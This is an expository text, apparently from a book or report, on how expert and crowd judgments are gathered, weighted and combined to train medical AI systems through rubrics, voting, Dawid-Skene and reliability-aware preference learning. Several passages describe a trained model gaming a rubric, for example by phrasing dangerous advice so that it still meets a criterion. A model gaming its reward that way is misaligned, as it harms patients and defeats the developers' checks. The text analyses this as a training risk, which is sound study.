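Experts can also rate smaller pieces of an answer. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used 100 questions from real patients, each answered by a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Six physicians took part, with three rating each answer. They rated whole answers in some sessions and up to six individual sentences per answer in others. The table shows how well they agreed, measured with a version of kappa.

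| Quality | Whole answer | Each sentence | Sentence ratings combined into one verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medically correct | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevant to the question | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicates the risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Physicians agreed more about correctness but much less about relevance when they rated each sentence instead of the whole answer. Bologna and colleagues suggest that a physician can check a factual claim by itself but needs the whole answer to judge whether a sentence is relevant.

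The improvement for correctness is less certain than it looks. The researchers used Randolph's kappa, which calculates chance agreement only from the number of categories, not from how often people use each one. With three categories, a value of 0.90 means that the physicians agreed about 93% of the time. But the physicians found almost no errors, and the average correctness score was about 0.97 out of 1. If each physician calls 97% of sentences correct, two of them will agree about 94% of the time by chance, so an ordinary kappa might be close to zero. Elhassan and colleagues used a kappa that accounts for how often people use each category, and accuracy was one of the qualities their clinicians agreed about least.

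There is better evidence that rating sentences reduces a bias towards long answers. Physicians' answers were the shortest, at about 106 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 124 for GPT-4 and 170 for Llama. When raters judged whole answers, they gave the physicians' answers 0.78 for correctness, compared with 0.92 and 0.93 for the two models. When they judged individual sentences, the physicians' answers got 0.99, GPT-4's 0.98 and Llama's 0.93. The raters apparently marked short answers down for correctness even though they found nearly every sentence correct. Some of them may have been penalising omissions, which is reasonable but is a judgment of completeness rather than correctness.

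Physicians took 460 seconds to rate an answer sentence by sentence and 239 seconds to rate it as a whole. At their pay of $25 an hour, that is about $3.20 and $1.66 per answer. Rating three sentences instead of six gave similar results for about half the cost, but a developer who samples sentences could miss one that contains a fatal dose.

Agreement about risks was poor under both methods, probably because rating them depends on noticing what an answer leaves out. If a reassuring answer about ibuprofen omits a warning, a physician has to think of it unprompted. Bologna and colleagues suggest trying a checklist of risks. If a pharmacist writes down in advance that the answer should mention bleeding, anyone can check whether it does.

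### Turning a rubric into a reward

A rubric extends this idea to everything an answer should contain. Experts write a list of criteria for a question, and a grader, usually a language model, marks each one as met or not met. Each criterion has a weight, and an answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets. In most of these projects, the model being trained writes several answers to the same question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

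Suppose the patient on warfarin asks about ibuprofen again and gets two new answers. Answer C warns, in one blunt sentence full of jargon, that the combination can cause serious bleeding. Answer D is friendly and clear. It says that a few days of ibuprofen will be fine, mentions paracetamol as an alternative, and lists the back pain symptoms that need urgent care.

| Criterion | C | D | Equal weights | Pharmacist's weights |
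|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | Yes | No | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Suggests paracetamol | No | Yes | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | No | Yes | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Uses plain language | No | Yes | 0.25 | 0.10 |

With the same marks from the grader, the dangerous answer wins by 0.75 to 0.25 under equal weights, but the safe answer, Answer C, wins by 0.60 to 0.40 under the pharmacist's weights. Answer C wins only if the warning has more weight than all the other criteria combined, which is harder to arrange as the rubric gets longer.

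Equal weights did well in Dawes's studies, but the criteria in a medical rubric can differ much more in importance than grades and test scores do. A developer could try to learn the weights from clinicians' overall choices, but the weights would then reflect whatever influenced those choices, including a liking for detail and bold text. Without outcomes to fit the weights to, someone has to decide how much each failure matters, such as a missing warning.

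*ProMedical* avoids part of this problem by treating safety separately. Its rubrics have main criteria with weights that add up to 1, bonus criteria for things like empathy, and safety rules. If *S*<sub>1</sub> is the weighted score on the main criteria, *S*<sub>2</sub> the number of bonuses and *S*<sub>3</sub> the number of safety violations, the reward is

$$r = \min(S_1 + \alpha S_2,\; 1 + \beta) - \lambda S_3$$

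Here α is the value of each bonus and β is the most that bonuses can add to a perfect main score. The penalty λ for each violation is at least 1 + β, the most an answer can earn. If β is 0.2, λ is 1.2 and the weights are equal, answer D scores 0.75 − 1.2 = −0.45 because it breaks a rule against recommending dangerous combinations, while answer C scores 0.25. No choice of weights could make D win, because the penalty is at least as large as anything D could earn. The paper argues that without such a veto, training could trade safety for usefulness, but it offers this as a reason for the design, not as an experimental result.

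With a veto, an excellent answer that the grader wrongly flags for breaking a safety rule scores no higher than the 0 given to an answer that breaks no rule but contains nothing useful. If the grader wrongly flags 5% of safety checks at random, and a rubric has three of them, about 14% of safe answers would score no higher than an empty one. The language model might learn to avoid any advice that a grader could mistake for a violation.

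The physicians in *ProMedical* mostly corrected rubrics instead of writing them. Google's Gemini 3 Pro drafted the criteria, and medical professionals checked batches of 500 and fed their corrections back as examples until 96.4% of new rubrics passed. GPT-4.1 then marked the answers, and its marks matched experts' 93.2% of the time. This takes far less expert time than having physicians label 50,000 pairs themselves, but a physician editing a plausible list may not think of what is missing.

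Training a small language model, Qwen3-8B, with these rewards improved its overall accuracy by 22.3% and its safety by 21.7% on the project's own test. Physicians checked the test answers against the same kind of rubric, so these gains mainly show that the model learned to satisfy such rubrics. The trained model also performed comparably to leading models on UltraMedical, an outside test, which is more reassuring.

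Rubrics also seem to help physicians agree. Those who checked the test answers with a rubric reached a weighted kappa of 0.88, while the physicians in *ClinAlign*, who simply chose the better answer, reached about 0.40. The two projects used different answers and different versions of kappa, so the rubric may not explain the whole difference. In HealthBench, physicians who judged one criterion at a time still disagreed on more than a fifth of cases.

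### Can a program do the marking?

RubricsTree, a system from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google, reuses one set of criteria for many questions. A physician-led panel reviewed 4,000 questions from real users of a personal health chatbot and wrote more than 100 yes-or-no criteria, arranged in a tree. For each new question, a language model selects the relevant branches and grades the answer on their criteria.

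The system's scores agreed closely with those of six experts, with an ICC of 0.876. An older automatic grader that scores answers on broad principles had an ICC of only 0.291. These are two different systems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting a judgment into parts. Only one of the six experts was a physician. The experts also appear to have marked individual criteria themselves. If so, the high agreement shows that the criteria are easy to apply, not that meeting them makes an answer good.

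Zhang and colleagues also ran a test similar to planting errors in answers. They gave the chatbot false health data, such as invented glucose readings, and checked whether its replies scored lower than replies based on the true data. RubricsTree scored them lower in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of question, while the older grader did so in only 49% to 58%. When the researchers instead withheld important care instructions from the chatbot, RubricsTree detected the omission in only 63% to 76% of cases. Omissions seem to be hard for both programs and physicians to catch.

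RubricsTree divides each branch's weight equally among the branches below it, down to the individual criteria. Zhang and colleagues say this avoids the bias of setting weights by hand, but whoever arranges the tree still chooses the weights indirectly. Suppose the tree has two main branches, one with ten criteria about medical knowledge and the other with two about the user's own data. Each medical criterion gets a weight of 0.05 and each data criterion gets 0.25. A warning about bleeding would then count for a fifth as much as quoting the user's heart rate correctly, just because the experts wrote more criteria about medicine.

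The researchers used the scores to train three small Qwen models. The models' results on part of HealthBench improved by 40% to 67%, and the smallest model improved the most. The researchers compared each model with the same model before this training, not with one trained on the same experts' overall choices, so the study can't show which kind of judgment is better to train on.

Larger models improved without any training. Gemini and GPT-5.4 models scored 19% to 66% higher on a harder part of HealthBench when their instructions included the criteria and they could revise each answer once using the grader's feedback. Much of that gain came from the instructions alone. An overall verdict can't be used this way, because "B is better" doesn't specify what the next answer should include.

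### What experts can't write down

Written criteria are useful only if they capture what experts value. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tested this with nine experts who had scored business proposals on six qualities, including technical validity and innovativeness. The experts later described their criteria for each quality in a questionnaire. The researchers then tried to make a language model predict each expert's scores by editing the model directly with a few examples.

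Adding the experts' stated criteria to descriptions of their backgrounds made the model's predictions of their scores worse for seven of the nine experts, better for one and no different for one. On average, the share it predicted exactly fell from about 29% to 26%. Adding the experts' explanations of example scores didn't help either.

Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that some expert judgment is tacit, meaning people can use it but can't fully explain it. The editing technique may also be partly responsible, since its designers meant it to change facts in a model, not to teach it a way of judging. The experts had already scored each proposal in parts, so the study doesn't favour overall verdicts. It suggests that asking experts to apply a criterion may work better than asking them to explain how they apply it.

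The experts weren't entirely consistent. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, they gave the same score only 37.5% of the time, though every change was by a single point. The paper doesn't report the number of scores, and the percentages would fit as few as eight, so this is weak evidence that experts change their minds. It also isn't evidence against rating parts in particular, because an overall score could change just as easily.

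Omissions are a bigger problem for rubrics. Suppose a new answer, E, warns about bleeding, suggests paracetamol, lists the urgent symptoms and uses plain language, but recommends 10 grams of paracetamol a day, enough to destroy someone's liver. It meets all four criteria and gets a perfect score because nobody thought to write a criterion about the dose. A pharmacist giving an overall verdict would reject it at once. RubricsTree can also miss errors that its criteria cover, because the model that selects criteria can skip a rare but important one that an expert has written.

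Training can make such gaps worse, because a language model will learn whatever wording scores points. Answer D could earn the point for the warning by saying that ibuprofen with warfarin "raises the risk of bleeding, but a few days should be fine". It would then meet every criterion and still give the dangerous advice. A rubric that only rewards additions also doesn't penalize unnecessary ones, so the model could reproduce the preference for long answers that separate ratings were supposed to reduce.

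Asking for both kinds of judgment would catch some of these failures. An expert who has just marked four criteria has already read the answer, so giving an overall verdict takes only a few more seconds, and Ganzach and colleagues' interviews suggest that it adds information. The verdict is most useful when it conflicts with the total. If a pharmacist gives answer E full marks and then rejects it, the developer can ask why and add a rule about doses to the rubric before using it to train the model.

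## How should expert judgments be combined when there is a right answer?

Pharmacists will sometimes disagree, whether they give overall verdicts or check answers against a rubric, and the developer has to combine their judgments into one training label. When the question has a right answer, such as whether a dose is safe, the developer wants the pharmacists' mistakes to cancel out. Disagreements about values need to be handled differently.

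### Averaging ratings

Suppose each rating is an answer's real quality plus an error, and a single rater's reliability is 0.2, about what Jafari and colleagues found when psychiatrists rated correctness. Real differences between answers then make up 20% of the variance in ratings, and errors make up 80%. Averaging *k* raters leaves the real differences alone and divides the variance of the errors by *k*, if the errors are independent. For a single-rater reliability of *r*, the reliability of the average is therefore

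$$R_k = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k} = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. With *r* at 0.2, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.43, rising to 0.71 with ten raters and 0.80 with sixteen. The first few raters help most, since going from one to three adds 0.23 while going from 13 to 16 adds less than 0.04. If a clearer question raised *r* to 0.4, six raters would do as well as sixteen do at 0.2.

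The formula treats anything the raters share as real quality. Suppose half of the 0.2 comes from accuracy and half from a common liking for long answers. The average of sixteen raters would still have a reliability of 0.80, but its correlation with accuracy would be only 0.63, and adding more raters could never raise it above 0.71.

### How many crowd votes is an expert worth?

When annotators choose between two answers, the equivalent of averaging is a majority vote. Suppose a pharmacist picks the more accurate answer 85% of the time and a crowd annotator picks it 65% of the time. If crowd annotators make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least six out of eleven are right is

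$$\sum_{j=6}^{11}\binom{11}{j}\,0.65^{\,j}\;0.35^{\,11-j} \approx 0.85$$

So eleven crowd votes are about as good as one pharmacist. Three votes would be right 72% of the time and seven votes 80%.

For a crowd annotator with accuracy *p*, the number of votes that match one expert is roughly

$$m \approx \frac{p(1-p)\,z^2}{\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2}$$

Here *z* is the point on a standard bell curve where the share of the area below it equals the expert's accuracy. For an expert who is 85% accurate, *z* is 1.04. The result is very sensitive to how good the crowd is.

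| Crowd annotator's accuracy | Votes needed to match an expert at 85% |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 106 |
| 60% | about 26 |
| 65% | about 11 |
| 70% | about 6 |
| 75% | about 3 |

If a crowd annotator is right 65% of the time, the pharmacist is the better purchase if she costs less than eleven times as much. At 20 times the price, the developer could buy 19 crowd votes with the same money and be right 91% of the time. The break-even price falls if the developer needs higher accuracy. Three pharmacists voting together are right 94% of the time, and 25 crowd annotators can match them, so the break-even price at that accuracy is about eight times the crowd's.

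All of this depends on annotators making their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that 20% of the pairs involve a drug interaction most people have never heard of, and only 25% of crowd annotators get those right, while 75% get the others right. Average accuracy is still 65%. But a majority of eleven is now right on 96.6% of the ordinary pairs and 3.4% of the interaction pairs, or 78% overall. On the interaction pairs, the majority is much less accurate than a single annotator. More votes would bring the overall figure closer to 80% but never above it, so a crowd of any size would be less accurate than the pharmacist.

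More generally, if most of the crowd is wrong on a share *s* of the pairs, the majority's accuracy can't exceed 1 − *s*, no matter how many votes the developer buys. The developer would do best to split the work, with eleven crowd votes on each ordinary pair and one pharmacist on each interaction pair. Then 94% of the labels would be right. If a pharmacist costs as much as eleven crowd annotators, splitting the work costs the same as using either group for every pair.

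The developer has to know which pairs to send to the pharmacist. Predicting where annotators will disagree is difficult, as Borgohain and Mariathas found with physicians, but a program can easily pick out questions that mention two medicines. It would miss a question about ibuprofen from a patient who doesn't mention taking warfarin.

### More labels per pair, or more pairs?

A developer with money for 300 crowd labels could label 300 pairs once or 100 pairs three times. Suppose the reward model could learn the same rule from every pair, for example that a missing warning matters more than a pleasant tone. About 65% of single labels would agree with the rule, which is 5.4 standard errors above an even split. Taking the majority of three labels on each of 100 pairs would raise agreement to 72%, but because there are fewer final labels, this is only 4.9 standard errors above an even split.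 About 240 single labels would do as well, so taking the majority would waste a fifth of the budget.

Training on all three votes instead of the majority avoids that waste, but the reward model is still trained on a third as many different questions. This fits Kaufmann and colleagues' finding that, with MultiPref, training on the average of four annotators' opinions worked no better than training on one annotator's label picked at random. By the same measure, a pharmacist's label is worth just under ten crowd labels for training, if the crowd's mistakes are independent.

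Repeated labels make more sense in a test set, where a wrong label directly lowers a good reward model's score. They also help when pairs are scarce or expensive to write. A developer also needs multiple annotators to label some of the same pairs in order to compare them.

The number of labels can vary from pair to pair. *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (2025) describes an earlier method, by Welinder and colleagues, that collects labels for an image until it reaches a set level of confidence or cost. A simple version would stop as soon as one answer leads by three votes. With crowd annotators who are right 65% of the time, the leading answer would be right 86% of the time after an average of 7.3 votes, slightly better than a fixed panel of eleven. Voting ends early when annotators agree, so a shared misconception would end it early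 with the wrong answer.

### Weighting annotators without an answer key

A simple majority counts every annotator's vote equally. If the developer knows each annotator's accuracy *p*, and mistakes are independent, the best weight for a vote is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The weight is 1.73 for the pharmacist and 0.62 for a crowd annotator, so the pharmacist's vote counts 2.8 times as much. One pharmacist can still match eleven crowd annotators, because the eleven usually split something like seven to four, and their lead of three votes has a weight of 1.86, barely more than the pharmacist's.

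Developers usually don't know how accurate each annotator is. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate this from the labels alone. Dawid and Skene were interested in errors in patients' records, and their example was a set of anaesthetists' assessments of patients. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* still uses those assessments to demonstrate this kind of model.

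The method describes each annotator with a confusion matrix, which has a row for each true category and a column for each label the annotator could give. Unlike a single accuracy figure, the matrix shows how strong the evidence from each label is. A cautious physician, for example, might label 95% of dangerous answers dangerous and 5% safe, and 30% of safe answers dangerous and 70% safe. This physician's "dangerous" label is fairly weak evidence, because it is only about three times as likely for a dangerous answer as for a safe one. The "safe" label is stronger evidence, because it is 14 times as likely for a safe answer as for a dangerous one.

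Dawid and Skene's procedure starts with an estimate of the right answers, such as the majority vote. It uses those answers to estimate the annotators' error rates, then uses the error rates to estimate the answers again, and repeats these two steps.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat each label the same 100 chatbot answers as dangerous (D) or safe (S), with these results:

| Ann | Ben | Cat | Number of answers | Majority | Chance of being dangerous after one round |
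|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | D | D | 17 | D | 98% |
| D | D | S | 12 | D | 82% |
| D | S | D | 12 | D | 82% |
| S | D | D | 9 | D | 69% |
| D | S | S | 9 | S | 31% |
| S | D | S | 12 | S | 18% |
| S | S | D | 12 | S | 18% |
| S | S | S | 17 | S | 2% |

The majority calls 50 answers dangerous and 50 safe. Ann agrees with the majority on 41 answers of each kind, so the first estimate of her accuracy is 82%. Ben and Cat each agree with it on 38 of each kind, so the first estimate for both is 76%.

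In nine cases, only Ann called the answer dangerous. If the answer is dangerous, Ann was right and the other two were wrong, which has a probability of 0.82 × 0.24 × 0.24 = 0.047. If it is safe, Ann was wrong and the other two were right, which has a probability of 0.18 × 0.76 × 0.76 = 0.104. Since half of all the answers are dangerous, the chance that this one is dangerous is 0.047/(0.047 + 0.104), or 31%. The last column of the table shows this chance for every row.

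The procedure then recalculates each annotator's accuracy from these percentages instead of the majority vote. Ann's estimated accuracy falls to 78%, but Ben's and Cat's fall further, to 70%, so Ann's opinion counts for relatively more in the next round. By the sixth round, the procedure rates an answer that only Ann called dangerous as more likely to be dangerous than safe. The algorithm, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", eventually settles at 90% accuracy for Ann and 60% for Ben and Cat, with an 80% chance that Ann is right when the other two disagree with her.

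The method rates Ann highest because she agrees with Ben and with Cat more often than they agree with each other. If Ben and Cat had learned the same wrong rule from the same teacher, they would agree often and the method would rate them above Ann. The method also assumes that each annotator's error rates are the same on every question. Suppose eight of eleven crowd annotators get a drug interaction wrong. Their five-vote lead has a total weight of 3.1, so they outvote a pharmacist with a weight of 1.73, even though the method has correctly estimated that the pharmacist is the most accurate annotator.

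In most preference datasets, not every annotator labels every item. *Data coding models*, a page in the manual for the statistics program Stan, describes extending its model to handle this as relatively straightforward.

### Reliability estimates on real preference data

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied Dawid and Skene's method to MultiPref's expert and crowd labels. Each annotator's confusion matrix had three categories: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they are tied. Huang and colleagues dropped pairs that the method classified as ties, gave more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed, and trained chatbots on the remaining pairs without a separate reward model.

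For a chatbot based on Llama 3, the method raised the Arena Hard score from 43.7% to 46.6%. For one based on Qwen2.5, the score fell from 78.2% to 77.1%, although the method helped in most of the other comparisons. An AI judge did the scoring, so the results reflect its preferences and don't measure whether the labels became more accurate.

Much of the gain may come from removing disputed pairs. The method classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple averaging. Simply dropping the pairs that annotators had felt least sure about raised the Llama model's Arena Hard score to 45.2%, which was about half of the full method's improvement. The method also helped on Nvidia's HelpSteer2 data, which doesn't identify the annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated the first label listed for each pair as one annotator's work, the second as another's, and so on. The improvement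 on that data probably didn't come from knowing which people to trust.

Their reliability scores are also hard to interpret. Each score averages accuracy across the three categories, so an annotator who always identifies the better answer but never declares a tie can't score above 0.67. The average on MultiPref was 0.646, and the lowest scores mostly belonged to people who had labelled very few pairs.

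### Testing experts on questions with known answers

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the "classical model" in the 1980s, a method that tests experts before combining their judgments. Researchers have used it to forecast the melting of ice sheets and the danger from a volcano on Montserrat. Experts estimate uncertain numbers, including about ten test quantities whose true values the researchers know or will soon learn. One test question in a study of food poisoning was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella.

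For each quantity, the expert gives a low figure with a 5% chance of being too high, a middle figure that is equally likely to be too high or too low, and a high figure with a 5% chance of being too low. If the expert judges their own uncertainty well, about 5% of the true values should fall below the low figures, 45% between the low and middle figures, 45% between the middle and high ones, and 5% above. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, explains how to measure the departure from this pattern. With *N* questions, and with *s*<sub>i</sub> the observed and *p*<sub>i</sub> the expected share in each range, it is

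$$2N\sum_i s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

The calibration score is the probability of a departure at least this large if the expert's stated chances were correct. If the four ranges contain 1, 4, 5 and 0 of the true values for ten test quantities, the departure is 1.5 and the calibration score is 0.68. An overconfident expert whose ranges are too narrow might get counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3, which give a departure of 15 and a score of 0.002.

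An expert who gives very wide ranges can be well calibrated but useless, so the information score is higher for narrower ranges. Halving the distance between the low and high figures roughly doubles the score. An expert's weight is the calibration score times the information score, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. Information scores usually differ by less than a factor of three within a group, while calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands, so narrow ranges can't make up for bad calibration. When researchers choose the cut-off that gives the best result, often only one or two experts keep any weight.

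*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviewed 49 studies with 530 experts. It weighted experts by their performance on 80% of the test questions and checked the weights on the rest. These weights gave a better combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. The advantage came from narrower ranges, since calibration was slightly worse.

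How the experts' estimates were combined also mattered. For the salmonella question, the average of 48 experts' medians was 533, and the true number was 200. Combining the experts' full probability distributions and taking the median of the result came close to 200, even with equal weights. Across the studies, averaging medians typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as combining distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. So most of the improvement came from asking experts how uncertain they were, and the rest from weighting them by performance. The 1.65 figure also seems to come from the same questions used to set the weights, which would make it somewhat too high.

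The decision analyst Robert Clemen made a similar objection in 2008, when most of the evidence for the method came from testing weights on the questions used to set them. He held out one question at a time and found no clear advantage over equal weights. Cooke replied that this test is biased against performance weights, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight when predicting that question. Holding out 20% of the questions doesn't remove this bias, so 42 wins out of 49 despite it are a fairly strong answer to Clemen, though they come from the method's developers.

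Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck. They shuffled the answers within each group 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert had a random mixture of real experts' answers. In 42 of the 49 groups, the real experts had a higher average calibration score than the group's typical shuffled version. If the differences were just luck, this should have happened in about half of the groups. Cooke and colleagues still estimate that in about a fifth of the groups the experts may not have differed in skill.

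Even when experts really differ, ten questions may not be enough to identify the best one. The ice sheet study had 20 experts and 16 test questions. Eight experts received weight under at least one choice of training questions, and for seven of them, the weight ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which 13 questions the researchers used.

A developer can adapt the idea to preference labels by including some pairs whose better answer is already known. Annotators could state how sure they are of each choice, and the developer could check whether they are right 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure. This check is useful because confidence alone is a poor guide to accuracy, as Kahneman and Klein warned.

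### Learning the reward and the raters' reliability together

Another approach estimates annotators' reliability while it learns the scores. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, add one number per annotator, β, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(B \text{ over } A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(r_B-r_A)}}$$

If B's score is 2 points higher, an ideal annotator with a β of 1 chooses B 88% of the time, and an annotator with a β of 0.5 chooses B 73% of the time. A β of 0 means the annotator clicks at random, and a negative β means they systematically prefer the worse answer. The algorithm alternates between updating the scores and updating each annotator's β, so it resembles Dawid and Skene's. But it learns a score for each item on a fixed list, while a reward model has to score new answers.

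Shejole and colleagues tested the method on two sets of real judgments with known answers. In the first, 4,091 crowd workers made 250,249 judgments about which of two people in photographs was older. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model ordered 79.01% of pairs correctly, and the new method 79.21%. In the second, 624 workers compared the difficulty of reading passages, and the new method raised accuracy from 68.04% to 69.59%. A method from 2013 did slightly better on this second set, at 70.02%.

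The gains were larger when the researchers added simulated spammers, up to 44% of all workers. The ordinary model got much worse, while methods that estimated reliability held up well. The organisers of the photograph dataset had already removed workers who failed test questions with known answers, which may be why these methods gained so little on the original data. A developer who screens annotators this way should probably expect improvements closer to 0.2 points than to those in the spammer experiments.

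*RE-PO* brings the same idea to chatbot training. For each label, it calculates the chance that the annotator was right, from the annotator's estimated reliability η and the probability *p* that the model being trained gives to the annotator's choice:

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta+(1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Suppose a pharmacist with a reliability of 0.9 rejects the reassuring answer about ibuprofen, and the model gives the pharmacist's choice a 5% chance. Then *w* is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or 0.32. In ordinary training, the label would push the model towards the pharmacist's choice in proportion to 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. With *RE-PO*, the push is 0.32 − 0.05 = 0.27, and it would be the same if the pharmacist had clicked carelessly instead of correcting the model.

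Training a Llama 3 chatbot on MultiPref with this method raised its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, which also uses an AI judge, from 36.7% to 41.1%. But the method also gained up to 7 points on datasets with no information about annotators, where it gave every label the same starting reliability. So it seems to help mainly by discounting surprising labels. The researchers checked its reliability estimates only on simulated annotators, which they created by adding random errors to copies of a dataset, treating GPT-4o's labels as the truth.

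Estimating raters' reliability requires an assumption about who is usually right. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a version of the β formula. Reversing every score and every β at once leaves all the predicted choices the same, so the data fit both versions equally well. The paper's method starts by trusting every rater equally, so it ends up following the majority. It learned the right ranking in all 200 runs with three reliable simulated raters and one who preferred the worse option. When only one rater was reliable and the other three preferred the worse option, it learned the reversed ranking every time and treated the reliable rater as the adversary.

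Real crowds are right about some things, so a pharmacist who agrees with them on ordinary questions would probably still get a positive β. But even then, the crowd outvotes the pharmacist on the interaction pairs.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) estimates a separate reliability for every comparison. Because there are as many reliabilities as labels, the method works only by assuming that most comparisons are reliable. Expertise is particularly hard to estimate from two-way choices, which make up almost all preference data. *REALM* (2026) simulated annotators with known levels of expertise, and its method always ranked them correctly. But on a task with two options, it estimated one annotator's expertise at only 0.28 when the true level was 0.9.

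### Should developers choose annotators by agreement?

Many projects judge annotators by how often they agree with everyone else, because this requires no answer key. *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* describes one such method, by Donmez and colleagues, which rates experts' reliability by their agreement with the majority.

Scoring annotators by their agreement with the majority can rank them in the wrong order. In the earlier example, where the crowd is mostly wrong about drug interactions, a pharmacist who is right on 85% of pairs of each kind would agree with the eleven-vote majority on 70% of pairs. A typical crowd annotator, who is right on only 65%, would agree with it on 73%. A developer who kept the annotators with the highest agreement would drop the pharmacist. Paying annotators for agreement also gives them a reason to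 guess the popular answer, and one who always guessed it correctly would score 100% while being right on only 78% of pairs.

On pairs with known answers, the pharmacist would score about 85% and the crowd annotator 65%. The test works only if it includes the pairs where expertise matters. Without any interaction pairs, the crowd annotator's score would rise to 75%. The test for the photograph dataset used pairs of people with large age differences, which catches annotators who aren't looking but not those who judge age badly. Sound answers with planted errors make good test pairs, if someone other than the annotators has checked them against a reference.

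The test also needs enough questions. With ten, the 20-point difference between the pharmacist and the crowd annotator is about the size of a typical chance fluctuation. With 50, chance fluctuations are smaller, and the difference is 2.4 times their typical size. Annotators may learn to recognise the test pairs, so a developer has to keep writing new ones.

Low agreement is still worth investigating, because it can result from carelessness, a misunderstood instruction or an annotator who knows something the others don't. Reading a few of the disputed answers will usually show the cause.

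### Rating alone before discussing

Every method in this section works better when annotators make different mistakes. If the errors of *k* raters have a correlation of ρ with each other, their average is as accurate as that of

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent raters. Ten raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are worth about five independent ones. If a confident senior physician speaks first and the correlation rises to 0.5, they are worth fewer than two. They would also appear more reliable, because they would agree more.

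Discussion can still correct mistakes that voting can't. If only one chemist out of four notices that an answer would produce a toxic gas, the others will outvote that chemist, but in a discussion the chemist can explain the problem to them in a sentence. Annotators should therefore record their own judgments first, exchange reasons, and then judge again separately. Keeping both sets of labels lets the developer see whether people changed their minds because of a fact they could check or because of who was speaking.

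Evidence on group discussion is limited. Cooke and colleagues mention sessions in which experts meet, discuss the questions and then answer individually. They consider these faster than separate interviews but worse at keeping each expert engaged. In their data, performance weights helped about as much whether or not experts met as a group. Cooke and colleagues didn't compare judgments from before and after a discussion.

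### A procedure for a small team

1. Separate the questions that have right answers from those that depend on values or taste, and use the steps below only for questions with right answers.
2. Write at least 50 test pairs with known better answers for each important topic, including some that turn on mistakes the public commonly makes. Set some of them aside for the last step.
3. Give the rest to a few experts and a few crowd annotators, and calculate each group's accuracy by topic.
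4. Where the crowd is right less than half the time, hire experts. Elsewhere, compare the price of an expert with the number of crowd votes needed to match one.
5. For training data, collect one label on most pairs and several on perhaps a tenth of them, to keep track of the annotators. For test data, collect several labels on every pair.
6. Have annotators label alone. Let them discuss only the pairs they dispute, and then label those again alone.
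7. Weight votes by tested accuracy on the topic. Dawid and Skene's method can fill in for annotators with few test results, but an expert should read a sample of the labels it overrules.
8. Compare the weighted labels with a simple majority on the pairs set aside in step 2, and use the majority if the weights don't help.

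## What should a reward model learn when experts disagree about values?

Votes and averages are useful when annotators are looking for the same right answer and make different mistakes. When clinicians have different standards, as the psychiatrists who rated chatbots' mental health answers did, averaging their judgments can produce a standard that none of them holds.

Suppose a patient in crisis writes to a chatbot at night, and four clinicians compare five possible replies. The directive reply tells the patient to call a crisis line now and not to stay alone. The exploratory reply asks what happened tonight and listens before suggesting anything. The blended reply mentions the crisis line as one option among several and asks a single question. The other two are a curt version of the directive reply and a vague version of the exploratory one. The clinicians rank them like this:

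| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two clinicians** | Directive | Blended | Curt | Exploratory | Vague |
| **The other two** | Exploratory | Blended | Vague | Directive | Curt |

None of the four clinicians would send the blended reply. Two think the patient would ignore the crisis line, and two think the single question sounds like a formality. But if they compare every pair of replies, the blended reply wins 75% of its comparisons, while the directive and exploratory replies win 62.5% each. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes scores the blended reply about 0.5 above either of them, so training would push the chatbot towards the blended reply.

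Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when annotators compare all pairs equally often, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their average share of votes, which voting theorists call the Borda count. If the clinicians compared only the directive, exploratory and blended replies, every comparison would be a tie. Averaging ratings would still favor the blend. If each clinician gives 9 points to the reply they would send, 7 to the blend and 3 to the rival reply, the blend averages 7 and the others 6.

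Compromise is often fine. Someone who wants 100 words and someone who wants 300 may both be content with 200. Compromise is a bad result here only if each approach must be followed all the way through to be effective, which the clinicians believe.

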